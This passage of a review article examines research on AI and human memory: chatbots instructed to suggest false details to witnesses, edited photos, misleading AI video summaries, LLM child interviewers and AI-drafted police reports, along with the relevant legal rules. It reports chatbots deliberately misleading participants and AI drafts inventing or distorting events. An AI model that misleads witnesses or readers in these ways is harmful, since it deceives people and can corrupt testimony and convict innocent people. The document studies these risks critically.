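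The test was about what had been in the article, so believing the rumour about the grants was no reason to say yes. But the chatbot was supposed to be discussing the article, and someone who had forgotten the passage might reasonably have assumed that the rumour came from there. The study can't distinguish that assumption from a changed memory. Hedrih adds that participants had only one source and no personal stake in the subject, whereas readers outside an experiment can often check another. Participants also took the test immediately, so it is unknown whether the errors would have lasted.

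### Why the studies disagree about confidence

In the image study, average confidence in false memories was 4.54 in the control group and 5.41 among people who saw videos of edited photos. Only this group's confidence was significantly higher than the control group's, and confidence in correct memories did not differ detectably between groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call the confidence result perhaps the most disconcerting in the study.

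The rise may come partly from how the score was calculated. Someone with no false memories cannot have any confidence in them, and the researchers do not explain in the paper how they treated such people. If they counted them as zeros, the average partly measures how many false memories people had, as the witness study's confidence score did. Scores varied more in the control group (standard deviation 2.04) than in the group that saw edited photos (1.09), which is consistent with this possibility but could also arise because an average of one or two ratings varies more than an average of four.

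In the article study, by contrast, Hedrih reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less sure of their correct memories than people in the honest conditions, and that their overall confidence was the lowest of the four groups that used GPT-4o. Pataranutaporn told Flam that misleading summaries had also made people remember less of the article, and with less confidence. But Hedrih describes the difference in how much the misleading-summary and control groups remembered as too small to rule out chance.

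Part of this disagreement arises because the increase in the image study was in confidence about false details, while the clearest drop in the article study was in confidence about true ones. The comparison with the honest conditions is also biased, because an honest summary or discussion repeats the article's real points, which should make people surer of them. The misleading chatbot may therefore have left confidence unchanged rather than lowered it.

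The way the false details were presented could also matter. The police chatbot gave witnesses confirmatory feedback, which tends to make people more confident. In the blog's example, the article chatbot brought up a rumour and asked for an opinion, which gives readers no reason to feel surer of what they had read. It might even make them doubt it, because someone who has read that the grants pay for shop security and then hears that they pay for surveillance has two conflicting accounts. A viewer who never notices that a photo has changed has no such conflict. These explanations are plausible but untested, because none of the three experiments varied the feedback or the type of material separately.

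## AI interviewers, police reports and the courts

Outside the lab, a witness who wrongly remembers a tattoo could send the police after the wrong person. Chan and colleagues raise this concern about AI in police interviews. Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry that people who have seen edited photos will give false testimony about the events in them. Jurors could also be misled if they see an altered picture of a case in the news and later mistake it for something shown in court.

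False memories are more dangerous when witnesses are confident in them, because juries tend to believe witnesses who sound sure. Loftus has often told the story of Steve Titus, a restaurant manager whom police near Seattle stopped in 1980 because his car resembled a rapist's. The victim looked at a set of photographs and said his was the closest match. By the trial she was certain, and the jury convicted him. Paul Henderson, a newspaper reporter, then found evidence pointing to another man, who confessed. Titus went free but had lost his job, and he died of a heart attack at 35, shortly before his lawsuit over the arrest came to trial.

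The case involved no AI and no doctored picture, and nobody knows exactly what made the victim certain. Confirmatory feedback is one known cause of increased certainty. In a 1998 experiment, Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield told some mistaken witnesses that they had identified the suspect, and those witnesses then remembered being more certain from the start. The MIT police chatbot gave similar feedback.

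Pattie Maes repeated the group's warnings to the Washington Post in October 2026. According to a Chinese summary of the article, IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), Maes was shocked by the results of the image study and considers the development very dangerous. She also wants AI to help people remember, and her group has built wearable assistants, Memoro and MemPal, that record parts of daily life so that people with failing memories can look them up.

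Some of the coverage that followed treated the image study as new, although the preprint was two years old. Leong's *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (2026) called it "recent" and blamed the false memories on reliance on AI, but the participants had only looked at pictures that the researchers had edited. On the same day, gen-ai.news' *AI-Edited Photos Can Lead People to Form False Memories* (2026) called the findings "new research".

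### Chatbots designed to interview well

ChatCharlie, a chatbot built by Dando and Adam, takes a witness's first account when no officer is available. Its questions follow guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. It does not appear to use an LLM, since Dando and Adam describe it as collecting answers to a series of questions and mention an "AI version" only as a future possibility. It is closer to the pre-scripted chatbot in the MIT study than to the generative one.

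Ninety adults watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third gave a short account to an interviewer, a third gave one to ChatCharlie, and the rest gave none. A week later, the same interviewer questioned everyone in person. The table shows the average number of details each group reported in that interview.

| First account | Correct | Partly wrong | Invented | Accuracy |
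|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |
| In person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |

The two groups that had given an early account remembered far more than the group that had not, with no significant difference between the two. The benefit seems to come from recalling the event soon afterwards, whoever or whatever asks the questions. Dando and Adam also write that both groups invented fewer details than the control group, but by their own averages both groups invented more. Participants' confidence did not predict their accuracy, which is another reason to be careful with witnesses who sound sure.

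Nobody in this experiment heard anything misleading, so it does not show whether an early account protects a witness from later suggestions. In other experiments, early recall sometimes protected people against misinformation and sometimes made them more susceptible to it.

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*. They showed 78 children aged 6 to 8 a short video of a man and a child talking and taking photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the questions for 40 of the children, while an assistant typed in each answer and read the next question aloud. University students with no interview training questioned the other 38. The students and ChatGPT received nearly the same instructions, which asked for open questions such as "Tell me what happened", because children answer these more accurately than yes-or-no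 questions.

ChatGPT mostly did not follow that instruction. About 63% of its questions were closed, and the researchers counted only one fully open question out of 435. The students did little better, with 58% closed and 3% open. The children gave ChatGPT fewer false details than they gave the students, an average of 2.05 compared with 3.45 (a table in the same paper gives 1.73 and 2.84). But ChatGPT asked fewer than half as many questions, and the number of false details per question did not differ significantly. It was more efficient, getting about as many different correct details from shorter interviews.

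Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT was competent at following best practice. This is generous, since by their own coding 71% of its questions were of types that experts advise against. They also describe the assignment of children as random, but it depended on whether a student had booked the same time slot. They counted false statements during the interview but did not test the children's memories later, so the study does not show whether either kind of interviewer caused lasting false memories.

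In a follow-up, *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) first asked people and LLMs to write the next question for 100 written interview excerpts. GPT-4 wrote an open invitation in 67.8% of cases and psychologists in 5.4%. Psychologists offered the child a fixed choice of answers in 31.4% of cases and GPT-4 in 3.7%.

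In live interviews the result was reversed. GPT-4 conducted 16 ten-minute interviews with simulated children, and averaged 8.7 recommended questions and 17.7 of the kinds to avoid. Professionals averaged 18.8 and 6.8. Most of the professionals had already received feedback on practice interviews, which probably helped them. An algorithm classified GPT-4's questions while people classified the professionals'. The two methods agreed on only about three-quarters of a sample, but that disagreement is too small to explain the gap. A model that can write a good question for a transcript may still start asking poor ones as a conversation goes on. Both LLM studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

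None of these systems had false details to suggest to witnesses. ChatCharlie's questions were fixed, and the LLMs were not given information about what was in the video, whereas the MIT researchers gave their chatbot false details and instructed it to treat them as correct. In a real investigation, the police might give an LLM the case file so that it could ask more relevant questions. If the file contained a mistake, the LLM could mislead a witness without anyone intending it. No study here tested this, although it may be the most realistic way for the MIT result to occur in practice.

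### A wrong summary of a video

A witness can also pick up mistakes from an AI-written text without being interviewed. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first tested how accurately AI summarises a video, then whether a wrong summary changes what viewers remember.

In the first stage, the researchers used two animated clips of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian, which were almost identical except that one showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each write five summaries of each clip, 20 in all, with instructions to be factual and not to speculate. Every summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and 60% added things that were not in the video. The summaries left out an average of 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of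 the 20 did not mention that the car hit anyone.

In the second stage, 331 people watched one of the clips and read a summary of it a day or two later. The summary gave either the correct sign or the wrong one. Participants then answered 12 two-choice questions. The researchers excluded three people who failed attention checks. Among the rest, 83.6% of those given an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those given a misleading one. Accuracy was 96.6% on whether it was day or night, a detail the summaries had not changed.

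The gap of 39 percentage points is large, but it includes both the harm from inaccurate summaries and the help from accurate ones, which reminded people of the correct sign. Everyone read a summary, and people who had read none would probably have scored between the two groups. The image study had the same problem. The question about the sign offered only the true sign and the false one, the format that McCloskey and Zaragoza criticised, so a wrong answer may reflect trust in the summary rather than a changed memory.

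The two stages are less closely connected than the headlines suggested. The researchers created the error about the sign by splicing together AI-generated sentences. The most notable error in the unedited summaries was that they left out the collision, and nobody has tested whether reading such a summary makes people forget that they saw one. The omission might instead make them distrust the whole text. SmarterArticles argues that the first stage showed errors "of exactly this kind" to be routine, but leaving out an event is a different kind of error from swapping a sign.

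The researchers also told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), this made no difference to how many accepted the false sign, and neither did people's trust in AI or familiarity with it. This is better evidence on labels than the image study provides, because every group in that study saw a label. However, the label here only named the author, with no warning that the summary might be wrong. Earlier research on warnings suggests that a more direct warning might have helped.

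### Police reports drafted by AI

American police officers now use AI to write first drafts of their reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes three methods. An officer can type in the facts, answer the system's questions aloud, or upload a body-camera recording, and must then review the draft. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, generates a draft from the recording's audio. The officer then fills in some missing facts and submits the edited version.

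The systems that question officers aloud most closely resemble the MIT experiment, because an officer at the scene is also a witness. If a system asked what the suspect did with the knife when the officer had not mentioned one, the question would be misleading. It is unknown how often these products ask such questions.

Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it affects decisions about detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. Most cases in the United States end in a plea, so in many cases the officer is never cross-examined about the report.

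Some errors in AI-drafted police reports are easy to catch. In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up the sound of Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* from a television, and the AI's report said the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) calls this the safest kind of error because no supervisor would approve it. A more dangerous draft might say a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it. The draft would then describe a man going for a gun, and an officer reading it at the end of a shift may not notice the difference.

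Less obvious errors are common in tests of AI on body-camera footage. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that models could not identify basic details, such as whether an officer had drawn a gun or handcuffed someone, in one out of four cases. In *From Weapons to Events* (2026), 13.6% to 29.5% of the events that models listed had no support in the footage, and the models attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances to the wrong speaker. These were experimental systems rather than the products police buy, and Draft One works from audio, so the figures are not error rates for real reports. Speaker errors are still relevant, because a report based on audio also depends on knowing who said what.

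Police departments rely on the officer to correct such mistakes, and the officer often checks the draft against memory. The Georgetown and Washington study suggests that reading the draft can change that memory. An officer who is unsure whether the hand went into the waistband may read that it did, picture it, and approve the report. The officer may later testify to it in good faith, and the report and the testimony will then seem to confirm each other even though the testimony came from the report.

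*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about police reports. In the study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it. Those whose report contained misinformation remembered the incident less accurately and also judged it differently, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer who was there may have a stronger memory to check the report against.

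Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: asking some participants to look actively for errors in the report, and showing some the body-camera footage. They call the safeguards "largely effective" in their paper but describe the protection as partial in a conference poster from May 2026. Both safeguards take time, and saving time is the main reason for buying the software. Techdirt's *body cameras* page quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying that Draft One could "potentially free up 25% of an officer's time". An officer who watched all the footage before signing would lose much of that saving.

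The problem predates AI. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) studied how misleading reports by officers affect people's memory of body-camera footage. An officer's own report can also be wrong, but it starts from what the officer remembers, whereas an officer given an AI draft reads another account first.

Some prosecutors have objected to police reports drafted with AI. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept them, and prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, and in Michigan issued warnings in autumn 2026.

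### Rules for evidence and for memory

R Street Institute's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Body Cameras with Artificial Intelligence* lists California and Utah as the only American states that regulate body-camera AI specifically. Utah requires a disclosure on any report written partly or wholly by generative AI, and the officer must certify having checked the report for accuracy. California also requires disclosure and the officer's signature, and police there must keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the final report.

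Keeping the draft lets a defence lawyer compare it with the footage and find out whether a disputed phrase came from the software. *From Weapons to Events* notes that police hold the footage and the logs, and defendants see them only through disclosure. The draft also does not record what the officer remembered before reading it, and an officer whose memory has changed can sign the certificate honestly.

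Court rules on altered media mainly address authenticity. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers a video must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the video is what that side claims it is. In 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. The Visual Evidence Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder finds that American courts still lack consistent guidelines on how to store, present and use video, and that deepfakes now cast doubt even on authentic recordings.

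These rules apply only to what the lawyers offer in court. According to Data & Society, in January 2026 the White House reposted a digitally altered image of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, at a protest in Minnesota. The image showed her crying, but she is composed in the original footage. Even if a judge excluded the altered image from a trial, a bystander who had seen it online might remember her crying and testify that she had. The court would then have no image to authenticate.

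The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It classes AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence as high-risk, which would probably cover a system that scored a witness's credibility. The list of high-risk uses does not name chatbots that only question witnesses or software that only drafts reports. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who are aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, although the duties for these systems do not apply yet. Awareness of that tendency may not help an overseer whose own memory has changed. The Act also generally requires providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, but it exempts some systems that the law authorises for criminal investigations.

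Other rules, most of them older than generative AI, deal with memory. American courts can exclude an identification if police obtained it by unnecessarily suggestive means and it is unreliable. Under the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Manson v. Brathwaite*, one sign of reliability is how certain the witness was when making the identification, but certainty is a poor guide if feedback has already raised it. A 1994 New Jersey decision allows a pretrial hearing on whether suggestive interviews have tainted a child's testimony. A court could ask the same question about a chatbot's interview, and might find it easier to answer because a chatbot can keep a complete transcript.

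Rule 612 is the closest federal rule for AI-drafted reports. When a witness uses a document to refresh their memory for testimony, the other side may be able to see it and cross-examine the witness about it. This can expose a suggestion in the draft, but too late to keep it from influencing the officer's memory. Preventing that would require a step before the officer opens the draft, such as writing or recording a short account from memory. The ChatCharlie experiment suggests that such an account could also improve later recall, and it would give the court a version of events that the software had not influenced.
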